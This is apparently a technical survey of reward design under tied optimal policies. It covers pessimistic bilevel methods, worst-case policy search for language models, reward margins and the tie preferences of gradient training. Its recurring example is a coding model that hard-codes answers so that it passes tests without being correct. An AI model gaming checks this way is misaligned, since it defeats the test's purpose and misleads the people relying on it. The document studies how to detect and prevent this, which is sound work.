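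The bound holds by the definition of $c(w)$. By the duality theorem of linear programming, each slack has some $w$ that makes the bound exact. This $w$ is how much intended return the worst policy loses for each extra unit of designed return it is allowed to give up. With the reviewer who catches B one time in ten, $w$ is 10.

The constant $c(w)$ is the highest return on the combined reward $w \tilde r - r^*$, which is $w$ times the designed reward minus the intended reward. The algorithms that search over rewards and the tests for large models both use some version of this combination.

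### Why searching over rewards is harder

Checking one reward takes three linear programs, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Finding the best reward is NP-hard in general, a result that Wu and colleagues credit to Ben-Porat and colleagues (2024).

Under the optimistic assumption, the designer can choose the reward and the policy together, as long as the policy is optimal for the reward. The usual method writes optimality as a condition for each state and action, which requires that either the policy never takes the action in that state or the action is as good as the best one available there. A solver represents each condition with a variable that is 0 or 1. The grid needs up to 80 such variables, which have as many as $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, combinations. Good solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the difficulty can still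 grow very quickly with the size of the environment.

The pessimistic assumption adds a third level of optimization. The designer maximizes over rewards and evaluates each reward by the worst policy among those that maximize it, which requires a minimization over those policies.

One way to remove a level of the problem is to have the designer choose a benchmark policy along with the reward. The worst-case policy must earn at least as much designed reward as the benchmark. A benchmark that earns more designed reward leaves fewer bad policies to choose from, so the designer has reason to choose an optimal one, and the problem doesn't need a separate condition requiring the benchmark to be optimal.

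Henke, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) use this device, from earlier work by Zeng, in *On Coupling Constraints in Pessimistic Linear Bilevel Optimization*. They prove that one can rewrite any pessimistic linear problem in their class as an optimistic one with the same best decisions for the leader. The class includes problems with requirements that every best response must satisfy. So for linear problems the third level does not seem to be a fundamental obstacle, and most of the difficulty comes from the search itself. Like the existence theorem that Salas presents, however, their result does not directly cover reward design, because their leader changes only the follower's constraints.

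### Two methods from September 2026

Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, collapse all three levels into one. They assume that the follower's problem is convex and that the leader's objective is suitably curved in the follower's response, along with some technical conditions. One of their special cases lets the leader change the follower's objective, provided that everything is linear in the follower's response. They do not discuss reward design, but it meets these conditions when the response is an occupancy measure. Their reformulation then becomes

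$$\max_{\tilde r,\, w,\, m,\, u} \; w \langle \tilde r, m \rangle - \sum_s \rho(s)\,u(s)$$

subject to $\tilde r \in \mathcal{R}$, $w \ge 0$, $m \in \mathcal{M}$ and, for every state and action,

$$u(s) \ge w\,\tilde r(s,a) - r^*(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s').$$

Here $m$ is the benchmark, $w$ is the exchange rate, and the $u(s)$ give an upper bound on $c(w)$. In the inspected coding example, the solution is $w = 10$ and $u = 9$, with always writing A as the benchmark, which gives $10 - 9 = 1$. The problem has a single level and no either-or conditions, but it multiplies variables together, so a solver can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

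The reformulation also does not create a best reward where none exists. Stein and Zemkoho give an example in which the leader can approach the best value but never attain it, and the multiplier grows without limit as the leader gets closer. The same happens in the grid with a costly bonus. For a bonus $x$ slightly above 1, the exchange rate is $1/(x-1)$, so a solver that keeps reducing the bonus toward 1 will drive $w$ toward infinity. A very large $w$ in the output is therefore a warning that the proposed reward has almost no margin.

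Stein and Zemkoho tested the method on six small problems with known solutions. It solved all six, averaging about one second each, while two older general-purpose reformulations solved four and three. This is encouraging, but these are toy problems, and the search procedure cannot certify that it has found the global optimum. They also prove that their reformulation never satisfies a standard condition behind fast second-order methods, which use curvature as well as slope. This may make the method hard to scale up.

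*Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) aims at larger problems. Its algorithm, SiPBA, updates the leader's decision, a candidate bad response and a benchmark response with one gradient step each per iteration, without solving an inner problem. In reward design, the bad response would minimize the intended return plus a penalty times its shortfall in designed return against the benchmark. The penalty plays the role of $w$ but follows a preset schedule. A second version, Sto-SiPBA, uses random samples of data.

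The penalty must exceed the exchange rate. The default schedule in the paper's deterministic test raises the penalty slowly, from 10 to about 10.7 after 1,000 iterations. That would be enough for a reviewer who catches B one time in ten. A reviewer who catches B one time in twenty has an exchange rate of 20, so the algorithm would still treat "always write B" as the learner's response and would underrate the reward.

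Both players minimize, and the theory requires the leader's objective to be concave and the follower's to be convex in the follower's response. Linear returns over occupancy measures meet this requirement, although each step would then have to project onto $\mathcal{M}$, but returns as functions of a neural network's weights generally don't. The paper proves convergence, along a subsequence, to points that satisfy a first-order condition for a local optimum. It also assumes that the follower's solution map is lower semicontinuous at the limit, so the guarantee may not hold at the ties that a cost-cutting designer tends toward.

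Cao and colleagues report three kinds of experiments:

- On an artificial problem with 1,000 variables at each level, SiPBA took about 2 seconds and came very close to the known solution. Two relaxation methods hit a limit of 400 seconds with large errors.
- In spam filtering, the sender adapts messages to the filter. Across eight training settings, the pessimistic filters always had higher average accuracy than ordinary ones (85.5 against 81.0 percent in one setting). The ordinary filters ignored adaptation altogether, so this does not isolate the benefit of handling ties pessimistically.
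- In inventory planning with bike-rental data, a network with 45,445 parameters predicts demand, and a tolerance around the prediction makes many order quantities equally good. The mean worst-case loss was 1550.7, against 1697.5 for a method that assumes favorable ties.

The breakdown by tolerance weakens the inventory result as evidence for the pessimistic approach. With zero tolerance, each prediction has only one best order, so the optimistic and pessimistic problems are the same. The losses in that case were still 1,566 and 1,706, a gap nearly as large as the overall one, so most of the advantage seems to come from other differences between the two algorithms.

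Neither paper applies its method to reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues list earlier applications, such as toll pricing and gene knockout models, but none in reinforcement learning.

### Searching for a bad policy in a large model

None of these calculations is feasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, and each is a separate state. The practical alternative is to search for a single policy that keeps the designed reward high and the intended reward low.

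The easiest approach is to build the suspected policy directly. A designer who worries about hard-coded programs can instruct or fine-tune a model to write them and measure its designed reward. A more open-ended approach is to train a copy of the model on the combined reward $w \tilde r - r^*$. With the plain tests, the combined reward is $w - 1$ for A, $w$ for B and 0 for C, so B scores highest for any positive $w$. With the reviewer who catches B one time in ten, B averages $0.9w$ and scores highest only if $w$ is below 10. By trying several weights, the designer can find how much designed reward the model must give up before its behavior becomes unacceptable. The weight should not be zero, since the model could then write failing programs, from which the designer would learn nothing about the designed reward.

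The designer usually doesn't know the highest possible designed return, but can use the ordinarily trained model as a benchmark. If the search finds a policy that earns at least as much designed reward but behaves unacceptably, the designed reward gives no reason to expect the good model rather than the bad one. One such policy, measured on fresh samples, is enough to refute a claimed guarantee.

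A failed search proves much less, because the bound on the worst case needs the true maximum $c(w)$, and training may deliver a policy that falls short of it. In the inspected example with $w = 5$, always writing B earns 4.5 on the combined reward and always writing A earns 4. If the search gets stuck at A, a designer who treats 4 as the maximum will conclude that a designed return of 0.95 guarantees an intended return of at least $5 \times 0.95 - 4 = 0.75$, when the true worst case is 0.5.

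A search can fail simply because the bad output is rare. If the starting model writes B once in a million attempts, 100,000 samples will contain no B about 90 percent of the time, and training cannot reinforce an output that is never sampled. It therefore makes sense to run the same search first on a reward with a known flaw, such as the plain tests. If the search misses the hard-coded program there, its failure to find a bad output under another reward is almost no evidence that none exists.

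A failed search that passes this check is still some evidence about ordinary training from the same starting model with a similar budget. Ordinary training pushes the model less strongly toward the bad policy, so it will probably miss that policy too. The evidence is weaker for a longer run or a different starting model, and it does not cover prompts that the search did not include.

All of these methods, including the linear programs, also require a way to measure the intended reward. A designer who could measure it easily would train on it, so the measure is usually one that is impractical for training but practical for an audit, such as expert review or a much larger set of tests. The search will exploit any errors in this measure. For example, a model trained to fail a larger set of tests could learn to write correct programs that fail only because of faults in the tests, like those in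 Zhang's extra tests, and the designer would mistake these failures for bad behavior. The opposite error, giving full marks to some kind of bad program, is more dangerous because nothing then steers the search toward that kind of program.

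## Changing the reward so that every best policy is acceptable

If the worst optimal policy for a reward is unacceptable, the designer can try to change the reward so that this policy is no longer optimal. A tiny change is enough to break a tie if the learner maximizes perfectly. Real learners usually stop a little short of the maximum, so a reliable repair has to make the unacceptable policies score lower than acceptable ones by a definite margin. Whether the designer can do this depends mostly on what the reward can detect.

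### The smallest fix

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who pays an agent bonuses for particular actions, up to a total budget. The main analysis optimistically assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor. An appendix shows how to drop this assumption by spending a small extra amount $\varepsilon$ to make the wanted policy the agent's only optimal one.

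Adding the same small bonus in every state for the action that the wanted policy takes there can fail if routes differ in length. Suppose the wanted route ends after one step and another route takes three. An agent that starts on the longer route loses one bonus but can collect two later. The paper therefore doubles the bonus with each step away from the end. With bonuses of $4\delta$, $2\delta$ and $\delta$, an agent that leaves the wanted route at the start loses $4\delta$ and can recover at most $3\delta$, however small $\delta$ is.

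This result has several conditions:

- The wanted policy must already tie for the highest return.
- The agent must never be able to return to an earlier state. Text generation satisfies this, because the text only gets longer.
- The principal must strictly prefer the wanted policy to every other tied policy. The proof doesn't use this condition, so a designer with several equally good policies can simply pick one. Policies that differ from it only in unvisited states will remain tied with it.
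- The extra $\varepsilon$ must be available. In the four-by-four grid with a budget of 1, creating the tie takes the whole budget.

The fix is useful because the smallest bonuses that can change the agent's choice create ties. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's best path is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. Another path is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the principal. A bonus of 1 on the second path makes the two paths equally good for the agent, so the principal gets 3.5 or 2 depending on how the tie breaks. A bonus of 1.001 guarantees the principal 3.5.

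Deciding which good behavior to reward is harder. Ben-Porat and colleagues describe an agent that lands at random in one of many situations, and in each one the action the principal wants lowers the agent's own reward. The principal must make up that loss in full or gain nothing. Choosing which losses to cover with a limited budget is therefore a knapsack problem, so finding the best reward is NP-hard in general. For tree-shaped environments, the paper gives an efficient algorithm that matches the best result for the original budget by slightly exceeding that budget.

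### How large the margin has to be

A learner that can stop slightly short of the maximum reward can ignore a bonus of 0.001. In the coding example, suppose a reviewer catches the hard-coded program B with probability $q$. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward can then write B with probability up to $\varepsilon/q$ (or 1, if that is smaller). To keep this probability at or below a limit $\eta$, the designer needs $q \ge \varepsilon/\eta$.

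The same rule holds for any finite MDP with bounded visits. Every occupancy measure is a blend of those of deterministic policies. Let $\Delta$ be the margin between the best acceptable and the best unacceptable deterministic policy, and let $\lambda$ be the total weight of the unacceptable ones in the blend. Each of them earns at least $\Delta$ less than the maximum, so the whole policy falls short by at least $\lambda\Delta$. If the shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$, then

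$$\lambda \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta} \quad \text{guarantees} \quad \lambda \le \eta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the margin must be 0.5, so the reviewer has to catch B half the time. With $\eta = 0.01$, the margin must be 5, which even a reviewer who catches every B can't achieve if all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

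The designer can get a larger margin by punishing a caught program instead of just withholding its reward. If a caught program receives $-k$, B receives $1 - q(1+k)$ on average and the margin is $q(1+k)$. If a reviewer catches B 10% of the time, a margin of 0.5 requires $k = 4$. The penalty also increases the effect of false alarms. If the same reviewer wrongly flags the general program A 2% of the time, A receives 0.9 on average, B receives 0.5, and the margin drops to 0.4.

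Larger reward values help only if the learner's shortfall does not grow with them. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the margin by ten, but if the learner makes the same mistakes as before, its shortfall also grows tenfold.

### Bonuses with room for error

Wu and colleagues look for bonuses that still work after a small change. Let $x$ list the bonuses, one for each state where the designer may place one. For an occupancy measure $m$, define the region

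$$\mathcal{P}_m = \{x : m \text{ is optimal for the learner under } x\}.$$

The bonuses $x$ are an interior point of this region if, for some $c > 0$, $m$ stays optimal whenever the bonuses change by a total of at most $c$. They are an optimal interior point if $m$ also gives the designer the highest payoff achievable under the optimistic assumption. Wu and colleagues call the largest such $c$ the margin, but "radius" is clearer because $c$ measures a change in bonuses, not a difference in return.

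In the four-by-four grid, the route through square (3,3) is optimal for the learner when the bonus there is at least 1. A bonus of 1 is therefore on the edge of the region, while a bonus of 1.5 has a radius of 0.5.

Game theorists often suggest adjusting the leader's decision slightly until the follower has only one best response. This is impossible in the version of the grid with one obstacle removed, because each route ties with another. But with a bonus of 1.5, the two routes tied for best both cross (3,3) and the designer gets 1 from either, so the tie is harmless. An interior point only has to rule out harmful ties.

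To see why, suppose $x$ is an interior point for $m_1$, and another optimal occupancy measure $m_2$ has fewer total visits to the bonus states. Lowering every bonus by the same tiny amount reduces the return of $m_1$ more than that of $m_2$, so $m_1$ is no longer optimal, which contradicts the definition of an interior point. If $m_2$ has more visits, raising every bonus gives the same contradiction. All tied policies therefore make the same total number of visits to the bonus states. In the paper's main setting, this number is the designer's payoff, so all tied policies are worth the same to the designer.

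The guarantee fails if the designer cares about anything else. In another of the paper's grids, the learner's only reward is a bonus at (4,2), but the designer wants the learner to cross (3,3), where no bonus is allowed. One route to (4,2) crosses (3,3) and another does not. A bonus of 0.5 is an interior point for both routes, because both stay optimal at any nearby bonus, but the designer gets 1 from the first and 0 from the second. The coding reward has the same structure when it uses only the tests. Any positive reward for passing is an interior point, and A and B always earn the same reward.

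For a general intended reward, Wu and colleagues use a stronger condition, in which $m$ must stay optimal after small changes to the reward of every state and action. Only one occupancy measure can then be optimal, so the optimistic and pessimistic values agree. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the grid with twin routes never meets it, yet a large enough bonus makes all the grid's ties harmless. Wu and colleagues leave open when a reward that meets the condition exists.

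### When the budget allows it

In the main setting, Wu and colleagues prove that an optimal interior point exists exactly when the designer can achieve the optimistic value without using the whole budget. The designer can check this by computing the smallest budget that achieves that value. In the grid, the smallest bonus that works is 1, so a budget of 1 fails and any larger budget succeeds.

They also prove that if any bonuses guarantee the optimistic value however ties break, then an optimal interior point exists. So if even the smallest sufficient bonuses use the whole budget, no choice of bonuses gives the guarantee. Bonuses that give the guarantee need not be an interior point. For example, two good routes may tie and each cross a different bonus state, so a small change in the bonuses switches the learner from one route to the other.

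These results assume that unspent budget has no value. A designer who values savings has a reason to move the reward back toward the tie, as in the grid with a costly bonus.

For imperfect learners, the paper proves a bound. Let $b$ be the difference in designed return between the best policy and the best deterministic policy that is not optimal. If the learner may fall short by $\varepsilon$, an optimal interior point still gives the designer at least

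$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{b}\right) \times \text{the optimistic value}.$$

In the grid with a bonus of 2, $b$ is 1, so with a slack of 0.1 the designer loses at most a tenth of the payoff. The bound follows from the same blending argument as the $\varepsilon/\eta$ rule. The paper has a similar bound for a learner whose objective includes a reward for randomness.

To find the bonuses with the largest radius, Wu and colleagues first compute the optimistic value. They then search for bonuses and an occupancy measure that achieve it and stay optimal when any single bonus rises or falls by $c$. Checking single bonuses is enough because every other change of total size $c$ is a weighted average of these changes. This search is a mixed-integer linear program, which is still hard to solve in general. On a laptop, it took 10 to 20 steps, each lasting between 0.2 seconds and about six minutes.

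The experiments compare these bonuses with those from the standard optimistic method. In each environment, a defender has a total budget of 4 for decoys that lure an attacker. The worst case below allows the attacker a slack of $10^{-6}$.

| Environment | Optimistic value | Worst case, standard bonuses | Worst case, interior bonuses | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 grid | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.087 |
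| 10×10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.061 |
| Attack graph (12 hosts and a start) | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 1.333 |

The benefit of interior bonuses varies considerably. In the attack graph, the standard method assigns a bonus of 1.218 to one decoy and none to the other, and an unfavorable tie-break reduces the defender's payoff by more than half. The interior bonuses are 2.667 and 1.333. They also gave the defender a higher payoff when the attacker acted somewhat randomly, with 0.655 versus 0.446 at three of the five noise levels. In the larger grid, the standard bonuses were already nearly safe.

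The margin in return can be small even when the radius is large. In the smaller grid, a slack of 0.001 lowers the worst case for the interior bonuses from 0.433 to 0.379. With the standard bonuses, the same slack lowers the worst case to 0.107. By the bound above, the drop for the interior bonuses can happen only if $b$ is about 0.008 or less, although those bonuses can change by a total of 0.087 without harm. The radius protects against small errors in the bonuses the learner receives. If the learner stops short of the maximum, the designer should check the margin in return separately.

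### Making every near-best policy admissible

Sometimes the designer wants to forbid certain actions but doesn't mind which of the others the learner takes. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) start from an original reward $\bar R$ and look for a new reward $R$ under which every $\varepsilon$-optimal deterministic policy is admissible. A policy is admissible if it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits. The designer also wants $R$ to be close to $\bar R$ in Euclidean distance and the learner to perform well on $\bar R$. If several policies are $\varepsilon$-optimal under $R$, the learner is assumed to choose the one that performs worst on $\bar R$.

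The slack $\varepsilon$ is strictly positive here, and the paper proves that a best reward exists whenever some policy is admissible. This avoids the earlier problem, where the designer can always get closer to a tie but must not reach it.

The paper proves that finding that reward is NP-hard, and that even approximating the lowest cost within a factor just below $\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}$ is NP-hard, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Both results hold for any fixed positive slack and any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The problem is hard because there may be exponentially many admissible policies, and the designer has to find one that can be made optimal at low cost. Once the designer has picked a policy, an efficient method finds a reward that enforces it at close to the lowest cost for that policy.

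The problem becomes easy if actions do not affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of discounted time spent in state $s$, and let $a^*$ be the permitted action with the highest original reward. For visited states, the paper solves a version of the problem that enforces a single admissible policy. It first finds the number $x$ that satisfies

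$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \max(\bar R(s,a) - x,\, 0) = x - \bar R(s,a^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}.$$

The new reward for $a^*$ is $x + \varepsilon/\mu(s)$. Any other action whose reward was above $x$ now has reward $x$, and the remaining rewards stay the same.

In an example with a single state, $\mu = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the permitted action has a reward of 1 and the forbidden one has a reward of 2. The equation $2 - x = x - 1 + 0.5$ gives $x = 1.25$, so the forbidden action's reward becomes 1.25 and the permitted action's becomes 1.75. Each reward changes by 0.75, so the Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards is $\sqrt{0.75^2 + 0.75^2} \approx 1.06$. Changing only one of the two rewards would require a change of 1.5.

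The reward has to change more when a state is rarely visited. If the learner spends only a tenth of its time in the state, the required gap is $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The permitted action must then have a reward of 4 and the forbidden one $-1$, which makes the size of the change to the reward about 4.24. A mistake in a rare state hardly affects the average return, so the penalty for it has to be large. The same should apply to kinds of prompt that appear only occasionally in a language model's training.

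The requirement covers only deterministic policies, but language models usually sample their outputs. In the state with $\mu = 1$, a policy that takes the forbidden action 99 percent of the time loses $0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.495$, which is within the slack of 0.5. To keep every policy within that slack from taking the forbidden action more than 10 percent of the time, the $\varepsilon/\eta$ rule again requires a gap of 5.

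When actions affect later states, Banihashem and colleagues propose a local search. It starts with the admissible policy that performs best on the original reward and computes how much the reward must change to enforce it. It then rules out one of that policy's actions, finds the best remaining admissible policy, and switches to it if the reward change and lost performance add up to less.

They tested the search in three small navigation tasks, using a score that combines the size of the reward change with the policy's performance, where lower is better. The search lowered the score from 14.96 to 3.82 in one task and from 9.46 to 7.92 in another, compared with enforcing the best admissible policy, and made no difference in the third. In the task with the largest improvement, the search chose a goal worth 5 over one worth 10 because enforcing it required a smaller change to the reward.

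Admissible behavior is not necessarily useful. In a task with a cliff, another method in the comparison produced a policy that moves back and forth between the start and a neighboring square. This policy stays away from the cliff but never reaches the goal. The paper notes that its search works only for environments small enough to list in a table.

### What the reward must be able to detect

All these repairs need a reward that differs between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. If the reviewer never catches B, the margin $q(1+k)$ is zero for any penalty $k$, so the designer has to improve the tests or add another source of information before adjusting the rewards.

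A reviewer who catches one kind of bad program may miss another. Suppose the model can write a fourth program, D, which hides its hard-coded answers so well that the reviewer never notices them. D earns 1 and stays in the optimal set with A. A designer who computed the margin from A, B and C alone would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

Adding a term to the reward can also create new ties. Suppose the reviewer catches B one time in ten, and the designer then adds a bonus of 0.1 for short programs. If B is short and A is not, both now earn 1 on average, and the reviewer no longer gives A an advantage. The designer should therefore recompute the worst case after every change to the reward, including changes made for unrelated reasons.

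A reward cannot always make every policy in an acceptable set optimal and every other policy worse. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions in each, where the only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable one optimal.

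The problem disappears if the acceptable policies can have different returns. Suppose the learner visits each state once, and the first action gives a reward of 1 while the second gives 0.9. The acceptable policies then have returns of 2, 1.9 and 1.9, and the unacceptable one has a return of 1.8. Abel and colleagues call this a range realization, since the acceptable policies can have a range of returns, all higher than those of the other policies.

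*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies can be the complete optimal set of some reward only if each state has a fixed list of permitted actions and the set contains every policy that chooses from those lists. So a reward that makes both "always go in one direction" and "always go in the other" optimal also makes zigzags optimal. A designer who would accept either direction can avoid this by rewarding only one of them. In text generation, the state is the whole text so far, so the reward can depend directly on whether the text is consistent.

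By the same rule, a reward alone cannot make a mixture the unique optimum. If playing rock, paper and scissors equally often is optimal, then so is always playing rock. A designer who wants the model to keep producing varied outputs needs a term in the objective besides the reward.

Ties also remain in states the learner never visits. In a two-state example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), the required action in the first state keeps the learner from ever reaching the second. The designer can fix this by starting some training episodes in the second state. For a language model, this means adding the kinds of prompts that training left out.

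### Why potential-based shaping cannot break a tie

Designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning. The best-known safe method is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, includes a short proof that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, the added terms cancel along any path except for the first one:

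$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

This total depends on the starting state but not on the policy. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, which preserves ties and margins, so it cannot improve the pessimistic value for any slack.

Suppose the designer gives square (3,3) of the four-by-four grid a potential of 5 and every other square a potential of 0. The learner gains 5 on entering the square and loses 5 on leaving it, so the route through it is worth the same as before. An ordinary bonus makes the route worth more because the learner keeps the bonus after leaving the square.

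In tasks with finite episodes, the potential must be zero at the end of each episode, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. If one goal had a potential of 1 and the other 0, the learner would keep an extra 1 (before discounting) for reaching the first goal. This would act as an ordinary bonus, which could break a tie but could also favor the wrong goal.

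A designer who wants to break ties therefore has to give up shaping's guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), potential-based terms are the only additions of this type that preserve the optimal policies in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward or shifting it by a constant. Any other addition changes the set of optimal policies in some environment, so the designer has to check whether it makes that set better or worse in the environment at hand.

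Some methods convert an arbitrary bonus into a form meant to preserve the optimal policies. Applying one to a bonus meant to break a tie would leave the tie in place, if the method works as intended. But it may not. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 conversion method that later work found could change the optimal policy. That later work proposed shrinking the added reward during training until it had no effect by the end.

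The guarantee is also less certain in language-model training. *TACO* applies its shaping term to whole responses and normalizes it within groups, as GRPO does, instead of adding an exact potential difference at each step. It therefore presents the theorem as an argument for the form of its reward, not as a guarantee about the trained model. A designer who uses shaping this way cannot assume that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, and has no reason to expect it to remove the unacceptable ones.

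## Predicting which best policy gradient training reaches

Gradient training starts from one policy and repeatedly adjusts its parameters in the direction that raises the designed return. If several policies tie for the highest return, the one it reaches depends on the starting policy and the rule for each adjustment. Researchers call a training algorithm's preference among these policies implicit regularization if it doesn't come from a term in the objective. When the objective contains only the designed reward, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, two standard training rules lead to very different rates of hard-coding in the coding model.

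### The coding example under two training rules

The untrained coding model writes the general program A with probability 0.12, the hard-coded program B with probability 0.03 and the failing program C otherwise. Suppose it has one adjustable score $\theta_i$ for each program, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B} + e^{\theta_C}}.$$

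Let $z = p_A + p_B$ be the pass rate, which equals the designed return. The ordinary policy gradient changes each logit at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - z),$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. The factor $r_i - z$ is the program's advantage, which is how much more it earns than the average output. The factor $p_i$ appears because changing the logit of a common program affects the return more than changing the logit of a rare one.

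Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move (in KL divergence) instead of how far the logits move. For this model, that cancels the factor $p_i$:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = r_i - z.$$

Both formulas assume exact gradients and very small steps.

Under the natural gradient, the logits of A and B rise at the same rate, $1 - z$, so their difference stays constant and the ratio $p_A/p_B = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}$ stays at 4. The probability of C shrinks toward zero, and the model ends up writing A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. This is the filtered model, the base model conditioned on passing the tests. A designer could produce the same distribution without training by sampling from the base model and discarding the failures.

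Under the ordinary gradient, A's logit rises four times as fast as B's at the start, and the gap then widens. Dividing one rate by the other gives

$$\frac{d\theta_A}{d\theta_B} = \frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e^{-\theta_A}\,d\theta_A = e^{-\theta_B}\,d\theta_B.$$

Integrating both sides shows that $e^{-\theta_A} - e^{-\theta_B}$ stays constant throughout training. If the starting logits are the logarithms of the starting probabilities, the constant is $1/0.12 - 1/0.03 = -25$. The three rates also add up to zero, so the sum of the logits is constant, which means that

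$$e^{\theta_A}\, e^{\theta_B}\, e^{\theta_C} = 0.12 \times 0.03 \times 0.85 = 0.00306.$$

At a pass rate of 99 percent, $e^{\theta_C}$ is $1/99$ of $e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}$. Solving the three equations gives $e^{\theta_A} \approx 2.752$, $e^{\theta_B} \approx 0.0394$ and $e^{\theta_C} \approx 0.0282$. A is then about 70 times as likely as B, which has a probability of about 1.4 percent. The same calculation at other pass rates gives the following.

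| Pass rate | A to B, natural | Probability of B, natural | A to B, ordinary | Probability of B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (start) | 4 to 1 | 3% | 4 to 1 | 3% |
| 50% | 4 to 1 | 10% | 8 to 1 | 5.6% |
| 90% | 4 to 1 | 18% | 22 to 1 | 4.0% |
| 99% | 4 to 1 | 19.8% | 70 to 1 | 1.4% |
| 99.9% | 4 to 1 | 20.0% | 220 to 1 | 0.5% |

Even the ordinary gradient makes B more common at first, because B gains probability from C faster than it loses probability to A. A designer who saw hard-coding rise from 3 to 5.6 percent halfway through might expect it to keep rising, but under this rule it would soon fall.

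These results don't depend on A being the better program. If the base model wrote B with probability 0.12 and A with probability 0.03, the ordinary gradient would make B 70 times as common as A by the time the pass rate reached 99 percent. The designed return would rise from 0.15 to 0.99, while the intended return would fall from 0.03 to 0.014. With the natural gradient, B would end at 80 percent.

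The outcome under the ordinary gradient also depends on how many separate outputs make up each behavior. Suppose the base model has twelve general programs, each with a probability of 0.01, and one hard-coded program with a probability of 0.03. General programs are four times as common in total, and the natural gradient preserves that ratio. But the hard-coded program is the most common single output that passes, so under the ordinary gradient its share of passing outputs grows from a fifth to about half when the pass rate reaches 99 percent, and to about 72 percent when it reaches 99.9 percent. A designer who knew only that most of the base model's passing programs were general could therefore predict the wrong behavior.

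Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the general law behind the ordinary-gradient case in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. The logarithm of $p_A/p_B$ changes at the rate $p_A a_A - p_B a_B$, where $a$ is the advantage. When rewards are tied, A and B both have advantage $1 - z$, which vanishes as the pass rate approaches 1, so in the coding example the ratio grows only about as fast as the square root of training time. The natural gradient maximizes the same expected return without changing the ratio. The paper's conclusion that the ratio grows exponentially under any optimization algorithm therefore does not hold for tied rewards.

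### Convergence to the closest best policy

The natural-gradient result extends to problems with many steps. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that in a finite MDP with discounting, exact natural policy gradient in continuous time converges to

$$\arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi^*} \; \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

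Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of discounted time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$. Among the best policies, training reaches the one closest to $\pi_0$, by a measure that counts only the states the policy visits. The theorem assumes that $\pi_0$ gives every action a positive probability and that every policy that does so visits every state.

In the coding example, the 80–20 mixture has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.15) \approx 1.90$ from the base model, compared with 2.12 for always writing A and 3.51 for always writing B, so the mixture is the closest. Müller and Cayci also prove that stopping at time $t$ gives exactly the policy that is optimal under an explicit penalty of this kind with weight $1/t$, so training longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

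When a task takes several steps, the probabilities of equally good actions need not keep their initial ratio. Suppose a model chooses between two opening tokens with equal probability, then passes 90 percent of the time after the first and 10 percent after the second. Once training has made the model pass every time after either opening, both are optimal. The filtered model still uses the first opening 90 percent of the time, and with a discount factor close to 1 the theorem's limit does nearly the same. Training therefore favors an approach that the base model already carries out reliably over one that it often gets wrong, even if perfect execution of either would earn the same reward. Hard-coding a few answers may well be easier than writing a correct general program, in which case this effect favors hard-coding.

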